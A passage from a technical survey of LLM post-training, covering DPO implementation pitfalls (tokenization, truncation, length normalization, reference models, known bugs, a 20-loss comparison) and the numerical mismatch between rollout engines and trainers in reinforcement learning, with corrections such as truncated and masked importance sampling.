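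Trainers can tokenize the prompt and the answer together or separately. Code from the chip maker Cerebras tokenizes them together and then splits off the prompt's tokens, because tokenizers like Llama's can give different tokens for the separate pieces. An older test file for Hugging Face's TRL trainer checks that it tokenizes them separately and cuts each to its own length limit. Many tokenizers have a single token for "blue" with a space before it. If the prompt ends with a space and the answer is "blue", separate tokenization instead gives a lone space followed by "blue", which the model would rarely write itself. The difference is probably small for chat models, whose prompts usually end with a special marker or a line break.

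Users have also prepared the same data in incompatible ways. In *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?*, a user of Hugging Face's forum noticed that TRL's official example left the prompt inside both answers, while the user's own code removed it. If a trainer puts the prompt in front of an answer that already contains it, the prompt appears twice. The extra copy cancels out of the standard loss, but the model learns to answer a repeated prompt. As of August 2026, TRL applies the chat template to conversations itself, so users no longer need to write this code.

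### Which end to cut

In August 2026, TRL's default limit was 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer combined. With a 900-token prompt, a 100-token rejected answer would fit, but a 200-token preferred answer would exceed the limit by 76 tokens.

| What the trainer keeps | Preferred sequence | Rejected sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The start (`keep_start`) | Loses the last 76 tokens of the answer | Complete |
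| The end (`keep_end`) | Loses the first 76 tokens of the prompt | Complete |

With `keep_start`, the preferred answer loses its end-of-turn marker while the rejected one keeps it. The update therefore discourages the model from stopping after the rejected answer, but never encourages it to stop after the preferred one. With `keep_end`, the two answers follow different prompts, although the derivation of DPO assumes they share one.

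If the prompt alone has more than 1,024 tokens, `keep_start` cuts off both answers entirely. Unless the trainer removes such pairs, each one adds a constant loss of 0.69 and no gradient.

An earlier edition of *DPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's TRL documentation, gives `keep_end` as the default for truncating long pairs. By August 2026 the default was `keep_start`, and the maintainers planned to remove `keep_end` in version 2.0.0. The same script can therefore train on different text under old and new versions if some pairs exceed the length limit. There seems to be no published measurement of the effect. The limits also differ between libraries. EasyDeL, another training library, allows 512 tokens by default, with at most 256 for the prompt. A 400-token prompt with a 200-token answer fits within TRL's limit, but EasyDeL would have to shorten the prompt.

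### Summing or averaging over tokens

The standard DPO loss scores an answer by adding up its token log-probabilities under the policy and subtracting the same sum under the reference model, so long answers tend to have larger scores. Some variants divide the score by the number of tokens. In the following example, the two rules give different results for which answer the policy has come to favor.

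| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 40 | |
| Sum | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Average per token | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The policy has moved in the right direction when measured by the sum, because the rejected answer has lost more probability than the chosen one, but in the wrong direction when measured by the average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.60 for the sum and 0.70 for the average.

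Summing token log-probabilities gives the longer answer in a pair more influence, while averaging them gives each token of the shorter answer more weight. GRPO's token mean and completion mean differ in the same way.

The two rules also need different values of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logistic function's input reaches 1 when the summed margin reaches 10, whereas the averaged margin has to reach 10 per token. Averaging therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss levels off. TRL offers the averaged version as `loss_type="sigmoid_norm"`, but its default $\beta$ is 0.1 for both, so a user who changes only the loss type would see the loss stay close to 0.69 for a long time.

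The option takes its length normalization from SimPO, a variant that also removes the reference model and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Hugging Face mentions only the normalization, so the option probably doesn't reproduce SimPO. Another TRL setting, `ld_alpha`, reduces the weight of tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. Setting it to 0 would count only the first 10 tokens of the rejected answer in the example.

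The choice matters even more for IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is again the log of the ratio between policy and reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target margin is exactly 5. The two answers' values of $h$ have to differ by 5 in total if $h$ is a sum over tokens, but by 5 per token if it is an average.

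Both answers in the example became less likely during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their scores. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than making preferred ones more likely. TRL logs the two scores separately so that users can see this. Users can add a supervised loss on the preferred answer, or choose `apo_zero`, which is meant to raise the preferred answer's probability. As of August 2026, TRL listed 15 loss types and allowed weighted combinations of them.

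### Where the reference scores come from

A trainer can run the reference model at every step or compute all its scores once before training. The results should be the same apart from rounding. If the scores are computed beforehand, the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory during training. It also processes the data only once, instead of three times in a run of three epochs, which is TRL's default. TRL still computes the scores during training by default. Its precomputing option doesn't work with streamed datasets or with a reference model that changes during training.

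TRL has an option to update the reference model during training. With the default settings, it does this every 512 steps, and the new reference weights are 60% the policy's and 40% the old reference model's. The effect is similar to that of ProRL's periodic resets.

With LoRA, the trainer doesn't need a second copy of the model as the reference, because it can switch off the adapter (the small set of added matrices) and use the frozen base weights. This works for a new adapter, which changes nothing at first. But if a user has already trained the adapter with supervised fine-tuning and continues with DPO, switching it off gives the model from before fine-tuning. The penalty then pulls the policy back towards a model that may not follow instructions. TRL's August 2026 documentation defines the default reference as the model's state just before DPO starts, which should include an existing adapter.

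The loss at the first step can reveal such a mistake, because it should be 0.69 for every pair. Dropout would also change the loss, but TRL and EasyDeL turn dropout off by default. A small difference can be intentional. Hugging Face describes how to load the reference model in 8 bits to save memory, which slightly changes its probabilities.

Precision affects the policy too. If a user gives TRL the name of a model, the trainer loads it in 32-bit precision by default, but if the user loads the model first, its weights may be in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. A bfloat16 weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, while a typical Adam update at TRL's default learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is about 0.000001. Without a 32-bit copy of the weights, rounding would erase many of the updates.

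### Known faults

Few published reports measure the effect of a DPO fault. Argilla, which makes tools for preference data, wrote in *RLHF and alternatives* that users who wanted IPO had to install TRL's development version because of "a discrepancy". It didn't name the affected releases or give a measurement. Using a sum instead of an average, or the reverse, could cause a large error in IPO, but the discrepancy may have had another cause.

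TRL 0.12.0 fixed a bug in the DPO, KTO and ORPO trainers that affected only mixture-of-experts models. These models usually train with an additional loss that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, but in these trainers the coefficient of this loss was always zero, whatever the user chose. The bug was in at least some earlier releases, probably including 0.11.0, and the fix came without figures on how it had affected trained models.

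In an informal comparison, *TRL/Original DPO*, a user found that the original DPO code did better than TRL by what they called a quite large margin. However, the original code ran in 32-bit precision with two full models, while the TRL runs used LoRA and bfloat16. Either difference could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show a fault in TRL's loss.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured the effect of a fault in another framework, oxRL. PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which shuffles the training data, uses seed 0 unless the framework supplies another. oxRL didn't supply one, so changing a run's seed didn't change the order of the data. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with DPO scored 51.18% on GSM8K with each of three seeds. After the fix, the scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO fell from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%. The original runs all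 used the same shuffle, which made the results look perfectly reproducible and happened to give higher scores. Other frameworks that don't pass the seed to the sampler would have the same problem.

### Twenty DPO losses in one framework

Li also used oxRL to compare DPO with 19 variants. All 20 methods used the same code for loading the model, preparing the data and updating the weights. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for three epochs on pairs of its own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training questions. Li ran each loss with five seeds, for a total of 100 runs, and measured accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions.

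With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and required a p-value below 0.0026. The table shows the top five variants, DPO and the bottom three.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
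| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CalDPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75% | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.115 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that people can safely use ordinary DPO.

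The experiment is too small to support the first part of that conclusion. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but ORPO's lead of more than four points wasn't significant at the corrected threshold. At that threshold, a variant with scores as variable as DPO's would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. The table's figures give an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's advantage. ORPO's supervised loss on the preferred answer may have helped, since plain supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions scored 54.36% in another part of the study.

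The seeds may not have been independent either. Twelve of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value for all five seeds, which Li attributes to the sampler fault. Yet every loss in the full results has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical training should have produced identical scores, because the model always chose the most probable token in the test. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy and reran only DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO from this group with the corrected sampler.

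SimPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than its loss. Li lists $\beta = 0.1$ for both SimPO and DPO, although SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. Li also lists a required margin of 0.5 for SimPO. At that $\beta$, reaching the margin requires the preferred answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected answer's by 5, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. The loss therefore keeps pushing the answers' probabilities apart, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

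The final training loss was a poor guide to accuracy. SPPO's loss rose to 84 and CalDPO's ended between 10 and 45, but both scored higher than DPO on average. All 100 runs used one small model and school mathematics, so they provide little evidence about how these losses perform on human preferences between chat answers, the task many of them were developed for.

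## Why the rollout engine and the trainer disagree

Even when the rollout engine and the trainer have the same weights and process the same tokens, they usually assign those tokens slightly different probabilities. Yao, Liu and colleagues described this training–inference mismatch in August 2025, using vLLM as the rollout engine and FSDP as the trainer, a combination that veRL supports.

### Rounding and the order of addition

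A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it has to round the results of many additions. In bfloat16 (BF16), which most training uses, only even numbers are available between 256 and 512. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256
256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258
```

In the first line, the exact result of each addition is 257, which the computer rounds to 256. GPUs usually compute long sums in 32-bit precision and round only the result, so real errors are much smaller. But a model rounds in every layer, and each layer starts from the rounded results of the one before.

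FP16, an older 16-bit format, would give 258 either way because it uses more of its bits for precision:

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 |

Developers prefer BF16 for pretraining because small gradients can become zero in FP16. But in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the gap between the log-probabilities that the rollout engine and the trainer gave a whole completion was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

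### How the two programs calculate differently

The trainer processes a completion in one pass, while the rollout engine generates it token by token with a key-value cache, so their calculations differ. The two also use different kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. For example, vLLM has its own fused kernel for normalization, according to Zhang, Ding and colleagues. The slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* report that vLLM also runs its output layer at a different precision from Hugging Face's Transformers.

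The number of completions in a batch matters too, because a kernel splits a long sum into blocks, and the batch size can change the split and therefore the order of addition. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason a model server can give different answers to the same prompt. During a rollout, the batch shrinks as completions finish, so the order may change several times within one long completion.

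Tensor parallelism has a similar effect, because using four GPUs instead of two changes how the partial sums are grouped, whereas FSDP does not split the sums. Even identical software can give different results on an A100 and an H100, because the two GPUs use different instructions.

Some teams quantize the rollout engine's weights to 8 bits (FP8) to generate faster, but this makes the gap between the engine's log-probabilities and the trainer's much larger. Li and colleagues, who ran the stale-data test described earlier, found an average gap of about 0.02 per token with FP8, compared with less than 0.001 with BF16.

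Some of the measured gap can come from how the rollout engine reports probabilities. With top-p sampling, the engine draws only from the most likely tokens. If those tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.50 is sampled with probability 0.56. If the engine still reports 0.50, the reported log-probability differs from the actual one by 0.11, five times the FP8 average. Retokenizing the text can produce even larger gaps.

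### Routers that choose different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared vLLM with Transformers at 6,000 positions in generated text. In a small Qwen1.5 MoE model, the two programs used different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers, and they used the same experts in every layer at only 8% of positions. The table shows the log-probability gaps for the most likely next tokens, with a dense 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model for comparison.

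| | Dense model | MoE model, all positions | MoE model, same experts in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.079 | 0.336 | 0.240 |
| Gaps above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% | 4.51% |
| Gaps above 1 | 0.0001% | 1.52% | 0.47% |

Different expert choices at the current token can't fully explain the disagreement, because large gaps also occurred where the choices matched. Yu and colleagues suggest that different choices at earlier tokens still affect later tokens through the model's internal state, but they could not test this because only 0.25% of tokens followed text where the two programs had made the same recorded choices throughout.

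The same disagreement has a larger effect when the model is unsure. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the rollout engine's, then

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a token to which the trainer gives 0.50 has a ratio of 1.86, but one to which it gives 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.02. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by less than a factor of two between confident and unsure tokens. Large ratios are therefore most common where the model was choosing between real alternatives.

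### How small gaps add up

The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so the per-token gaps in log-probability add up. Suppose the trainer's log-probability is lower than the rollout engine's by an average of 0.0005 per token. Over 8,000 tokens the total gap is 4, and the ratio of the trainer's probability for the whole completion to the rollout engine's is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02.

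Random rounding errors don't simply cancel out, because the rollout engine also chooses the tokens. When an error makes a token look too likely, the engine picks it more often, so the trainer tends to give the chosen tokens lower probabilities than the engine did. If the gaps in log-probability follow a bell curve, an average gap of −0.0005 corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 3% per token, in either direction. If the gaps are also independent, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's is about 0.02 for a typical 8,000-token completion, but above 5 for about 2% of completions. These rare completions bring the average ratio back to 1 and make exact reweighting very noisy.

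Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, derived an upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient. For rewards of 0 or 1, it is

$$2B\,\Delta_{\max}\,T^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest distance between the two programs' next-token distributions, and $B$ the largest gradient of a token's log-probability. One factor of $T$ comes from adding up errors over the tokens. The other arises because each error also changes which texts the later tokens follow. Tripling the length makes the limit nine times as high, although the actual error may be far below it.

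A large ratio for a whole completion doesn't necessarily mean a bad update. In Li and colleagues' FP8 runs, the total log-probability gap on long completions was 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000, even though no completion had more than 377 tokens. After a correction at each token, the remaining bias in the gradient was no larger than its ordinary noise.

### From on-policy to off-policy

An on-policy algorithm assumes that the policy it is updating wrote the text. The gradient it needs and the one it gets are

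$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for completion $y$, $\pi$ the policy as the trainer computes it, and $\mu$ the same policy as the rollout engine computes it. The two gradients can differ even if the framework sends new weights after every update.

In the two-token policy from the KL example, the gradient of $\log \pi$ was 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Suppose the trainer gives A a probability of 0.80, the rollout engine gives it 0.79, and both tokens have an advantage of 1. Neither token is better, so the average update should be zero. It would be zero if tokens were sampled with the trainer's probabilities, but sampling with the rollout engine's gives 0.79 × 0.2 − 0.21 × 0.8 = −0.01. This update moves the trainer's probability for A towards 0.79. If both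 advantages were −1, the update would move it further from 0.79.

Li and colleagues call this effect drift. GRPO's advantages average zero across the completions for each prompt, but not across the continuations from a given point within a completion. After a good start, most continuations succeed and their average advantage is positive, while after a mistake it is negative. Drift therefore affects the parts of a completion that the model can learn most from.

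The mismatch also affects the finished model. As Qi and colleagues point out, training improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from an inference engine.

### A reference run with zero mismatch

Mismatch is hard to identify as the cause of a collapse, because stale data, a high learning rate or a bad reward can look similar. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces VeXact, a rollout engine for veRL whose log-probabilities match the FSDP trainer's bit for bit. Both programs use the same Hugging Face model code and the same kernels, which always split and add up sums in the same order, whatever the batch size. The fixed order makes the kernels slower, so VeXact is mainly a diagnostic tool.

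Zhong and colleagues illustrated the ordinary mismatch by comparing the rollout and trainer probabilities of Qwen3-8B in BF16 along one sentence of a competition answer. Most tokens had almost identical probabilities, but after "The problem states", the rollout engine generated "that", while the trainer gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon followed by line breaks. One sentence can't show how often this happens. In a longer test with Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in log-probability per batch was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

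The main experiments compared VeXact with vLLM. Zhong and colleagues first used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with one update per batch and no clipping. This excluded staleness as a cause. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, were:

| | vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 score | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

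The dense Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact. Zhong and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, making four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. They tested vLLM with two ways of getting the old probabilities for GRPO's importance ratio. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. The reward fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero when the trainer used the rollout engine's stored values instead.

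If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the ratio compares the trainer only with itself and leaves out the mismatch. Using the rollout engine's stored values includes the mismatch in the ratio, but the update still follows the trainer's gradient. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage after an update with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can move another's log-probability the wrong way even without a mismatch.

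These experiments are strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse, since replacing the rollout engine was enough to prevent it. The GRPO result also held with three random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model. However, all the experiments used mathematics problems, and they don't show that mismatch causes most collapses in practice.

### The part that stays fixed and the part that grows

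When data are stale, the total gap also includes changes in the weights. Li and colleagues separated the two parts by having the trainer calculate each token's probability a third time, with the old weights that the rollout engine had used. Suppose the probabilities are:

| Program and weights | Probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout engine, old weights | 0.100 | |
| Trainer, old weights | 0.102 | +0.020 (numerical discrepancy) |
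| Trainer, current weights | 0.150 | +0.386 (policy lag) |

The two changes add up exactly to the total gap of 0.405, apart from rounding.

With an FP8 rollout engine, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. With a BF16 engine that never received new weights, policy lag grew about a hundredfold, and the total gap for a completion increased by about 0.7 with every update. When Li and colleagues combined FP8 with stale weights, the numerical discrepancy was the same as with FP8 alone.

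Policy lag can reinforce itself. An update based on stale data is biased, which moves the trainer further from the rollout engine and makes the next update more biased. The numerical discrepancy didn't grow this way, but it still lowered accuracy. Without correction, the FP8 runs with Qwen3-0.6B reached 26.4% on Countdown, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training. Because the two problems behave differently, a remedy for one can fail on the other.

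### Rounding or learning rate

Qi and colleagues call BF16 rounding the root cause of the instability. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. GRPO with BF16 peaked at 73% in veRL and 84% in Oat before declining. With FP16 in both the trainer and the rollout engine, accuracy came close to 100%. A BF16 trainer was also stable when the rollout engine used 32-bit precision, so low precision in the trainer alone did not make the runs collapse.

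Zhang and colleagues blame the interaction between mismatch and training. Their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply, and switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, which suggests that rounding errors are not just fixed background noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights to regions where rounding errors have more effect, though they didn't test this directly.

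This growth seems to contradict the steady numerical discrepancy that Li and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues made only one update per batch, so policy lag can't explain the growth. But Li and colleagues deliberately stopped after 40 steps, before most collapses, so they may have missed a later rise. The measure in *Beyond Precision* also adds up the gap over a whole completion, so it rises with length even if the gap per token stays the same.

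The two explanations are compatible if a collapse requires both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. VeXact prevented collapse by removing the mismatch, while the lower learning rate prevented it by shrinking the updates. FP16 reduces the mismatch without eliminating it, so it could prevent collapse in some setups but not others. Running VeXact with Zhang and colleagues' model and settings would be a good test, but none of these studies did this.

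### Signals in a training log

The average gap between the rollout engine's and the trainer's token probabilities can be low even when a few tokens differ enough to destabilize training. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces collapses to a few tokens in a completion, or even one. The rollout engine gave such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only about 0.01, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001. The team therefore counted the completions in each batch with at least one gap above 0.4. This count rose together with the gradient norm and the entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are.

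| Signal | What happened | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between rollout and trainer log-probabilities | Grew before collapse in the runs of Qi and colleagues | A sum over tokens also grows with length |
| Gradient norm | Rose as the run of Zhang and colleagues approached collapse | With GRPO and recomputed probabilities, reward fell long before it spiked |
| Completion length | Rose from 1,000 to 3,000–4,000 tokens about 200 steps before collapse | Can also rise when a model is learning to reason |
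| Effective sample size | Fell below one half at step 11 with stale data, just as training with importance sampling began to go wrong | Here it measured policy lag, not rounding |
| KL divergence from recomputed old probabilities | Stayed normal for 700 steps while reward fell | Doesn't include the mismatch |

Any signal computed from the rollout engine's text can miss a shift towards tokens that an engine with outdated weights almost never chooses. In two collapsed runs, Li and colleagues found this shift only by generating new text with the trainer's current weights. About 90% of the KL divergence from the starting model came from tokens that model had given a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapses.

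Users can log many of these measures without changing the loss. In ms-swift, the option is `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true`, according to Swift's *training inference mismatch* page. The values before the first update are especially useful because the two programs should have identical weights then. A large gap at that point can't come from staleness, so it is worth checking the chat template, the sampling temperature and the type of probability the rollout engine returns.

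## Correcting the disagreement between rollout engine and trainer

Developers can either change the software so that the rollout engine and the trainer give tokens more similar probabilities, or reweight the loss to compensate for the mismatch. Reweighting needs little extra computation, since the rollout engine has already recorded its log-probabilities. All seven frameworks in Pan's study offer some form of reweighting.

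### The update ratio and the mismatch ratio

PPO's importance ratio measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the text. When two programs compute the probabilities, the total change has two parts, which Yu and colleagues call the update ratio and the mismatch ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\, \theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}$$

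Here $y_t$ is the sampled token, $\theta$ the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the weights that generated the text. $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{rollout}}$ are the probabilities according to the trainer and the rollout engine. The corrected objective multiplies PPO's clipped term by the mismatch ratio:

$$k_t \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

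Clipping applies only to $\rho_t$, and the trainer treats $k_t$ as a constant. This correction has the same form as decoupled PPO, with the rollout engine as the behaviour policy. veRL's documentation uses the same three-policy scheme for both.

In the two-token example from the previous section, the mismatch turned an average update of zero into −0.01. The mismatch ratios are 0.80/0.79 = 1.013 for A and 0.20/0.21 = 0.952 for B. Weighting each token's update by its ratio makes the average 0.79 × 1.013 × 0.2 − 0.21 × 0.952 × 0.8, which is zero.

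### Capping or masking a token

The exact ratio $k_t$ can be very large for a few tokens, so truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces it with $\min(k_t, C)$, where $C$ is a fixed cap. Yao and colleagues proposed TIS on 5 August 2025, in the post that described the mismatch, and compared training runs of Qwen2.5-32B with and without it. The earliest implementation Pan found in a framework is dated 6 August. NeMo-RL had offered the uncapped ratio since April. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, TIS improves ordinary BF16 training and keeps training stable even with heavily quantized rollouts.

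Masked importance sampling (MIS) gives a token zero weight if its ratio is outside a fixed interval. The best-known token-level version is IcePop, which Ant Group used to train Ring-1T. The table shows both methods, with a cap of 2 for truncation and limits of 0.5 and 2 for the mask.

| Rollout engine's probability | Trainer's probability, old weights | $k_t$ | Weight with TIS | Weight with MIS |
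|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If an update then raises the second token's probability from 0.30 to 0.33, $\rho_t$ is 1.1 and TIS multiplies the advantage by 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. A cap is better than a mask if the large ratio reflects a real difference between the two distributions, but a mask is better if the ratio probably comes from a fault, such as retokenized text.

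### Correcting a whole completion

The mismatch ratio corrects the probability of the next token, given the text before it. But the rollout engine wrote the earlier text too, so a full correction has to multiply the ratios of all the tokens. Jiacai Liu, Yingru Li and colleagues proposed such corrections in *When Speed Kills Stability* (September 2025). Seq-TIS caps the product of the ratios, and Seq-MIS discards a completion if the product is too large or too small. With the same limits as before, two completions would have these weights:

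| | 100 tokens, one with a ratio of 3, the others 1 | 1,000 tokens, all with a ratio of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 2 for one token, 1 for the others | 0.999 for every token |
| MIS | 0 for one token, 1 for the others | 0.999 for every token |
| Product of the ratios | 3 | 0.37 |
| Seq-TIS | 2 for every token | 0.37 for every token |
| Seq-MIS | discarded | discarded |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.011 | 0.999 |

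The two programs agree to within 0.1% on every token of the second completion, but Seq-MIS still discards it because of its length. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that importance sampling is especially noisy when the weight is a product of many ratios. Capping the weight reduces this noise but can shrink the whole update. In the earlier example of 8,000-token completions with random rounding errors, the exact weights averaged 1, but a cap of 2 would lower the average to about 0.22.

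*P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, uses Seq-MIS with the geometric mean, as GSPO does for its own ratio. This makes the measure less dependent on completion length, but a single bad token now hardly affects it. In the first completion, the geometric mean is only 1.011, even though the rollout engine and trainer assign one token probabilities that differ by a factor of three.

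### Less noise in exchange for bias

Suppose the rollout engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.1, so the exact ratio is 100. The token appears in only about one in ten batches of 100 samples from that point in the text, but when it does, its weight is 100. The gradient is correct on average but varies widely from batch to batch. Capping the ratio at 2 greatly reduces this variation, but the token then has only 2% of its proper influence on average.

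Yu and colleagues found that, in an MoE model after reinforcement learning, tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the ratios. The theoretical upper limit on the gradient's noise was more than 20 times as high with exact ratios as with no correction. A small ratio can't cause this problem because it only reduces a token's weight.

How well a cap works also depends on the cause of the mismatch. In the Countdown experiments by Li and colleagues, TIS with a cap of 2 recovered most of the accuracy lost to an FP8 rollout engine but less than half of that lost to stale weights. They also tested score centering, which subtracts the average gradient of the log-probability under the rollout engine's distribution. In the two-token example, this average is −0.01, which equals the error in the update. Score centering needs more data from the rollout engine, which in these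 tests reported the log-probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at every position.

| Correction | FP8 rollouts | Stale rollouts | FP8 and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Training without a mismatch also reached 46.5%, so score centering fully made up for the FP8 rollouts. With stale rollouts, where the probabilities had moved much further apart, score centering did worse than TIS. Differences of a few points mean little in such a small test.

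### Making the probabilities agree

Switching from BF16 to FP16 is the simplest way to reduce the mismatch itself. FP16 uses the same amount of memory, and it stabilized Qi and colleagues' runs. But it has a narrower range, so very large gradients become infinite and those below about 0.00000003 become zero. Trainers try to avoid this with loss scaling, multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, still got invalid gradients with automatic loss scaling when they stored the trainer's weights in FP16, a problem they didn't have with BF16.

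Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, instead fix the order of addition, as VeXact does. A bit-for-bit match also requires the order to be the same for any number of GPUs and the trainer to calculate in the same way as the rollout engine. Gu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about two times. If generation takes 70% of a step and runs at half its normal speed, the whole step takes 1.7 times as long. That would be too slow for many teams, even though an exact match prevented collapses in the VeXact experiments.

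MiniMax reduced the mismatch in its M1 model by computing only the output layer in 32-bit precision, though errors from earlier layers remain. The output layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the token probabilities. In BF16, a score near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125. If the rollout engine and trainer round it in different directions, an unlikely token's probability differs by about 13%. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, the layer's weights take 2.5 GB in 32 bits instead of 1.2 GB in BF16.

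Of these remedies, only an exact match guarantees that an MoE model's router chooses the same experts in both programs. Rollout routing replay also ensures that both programs use the same experts. The rollout engine records which experts processed each token, and the trainer uses those experts instead of choosing its own. Because this covers the whole completion, it also removes routing differences at earlier tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 choices per token, so at one byte per choice, the records for a batch of 16 million tokens take about 6 GB. Both programs also need code to exchange these records.

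The GSPO paper describes another kind of routing replay, which keeps the same experts active while the trainer makes several updates. This addresses changes in the policy, not differences between the rollout engine and the trainer. Only slime offers it among Pan's seven frameworks.

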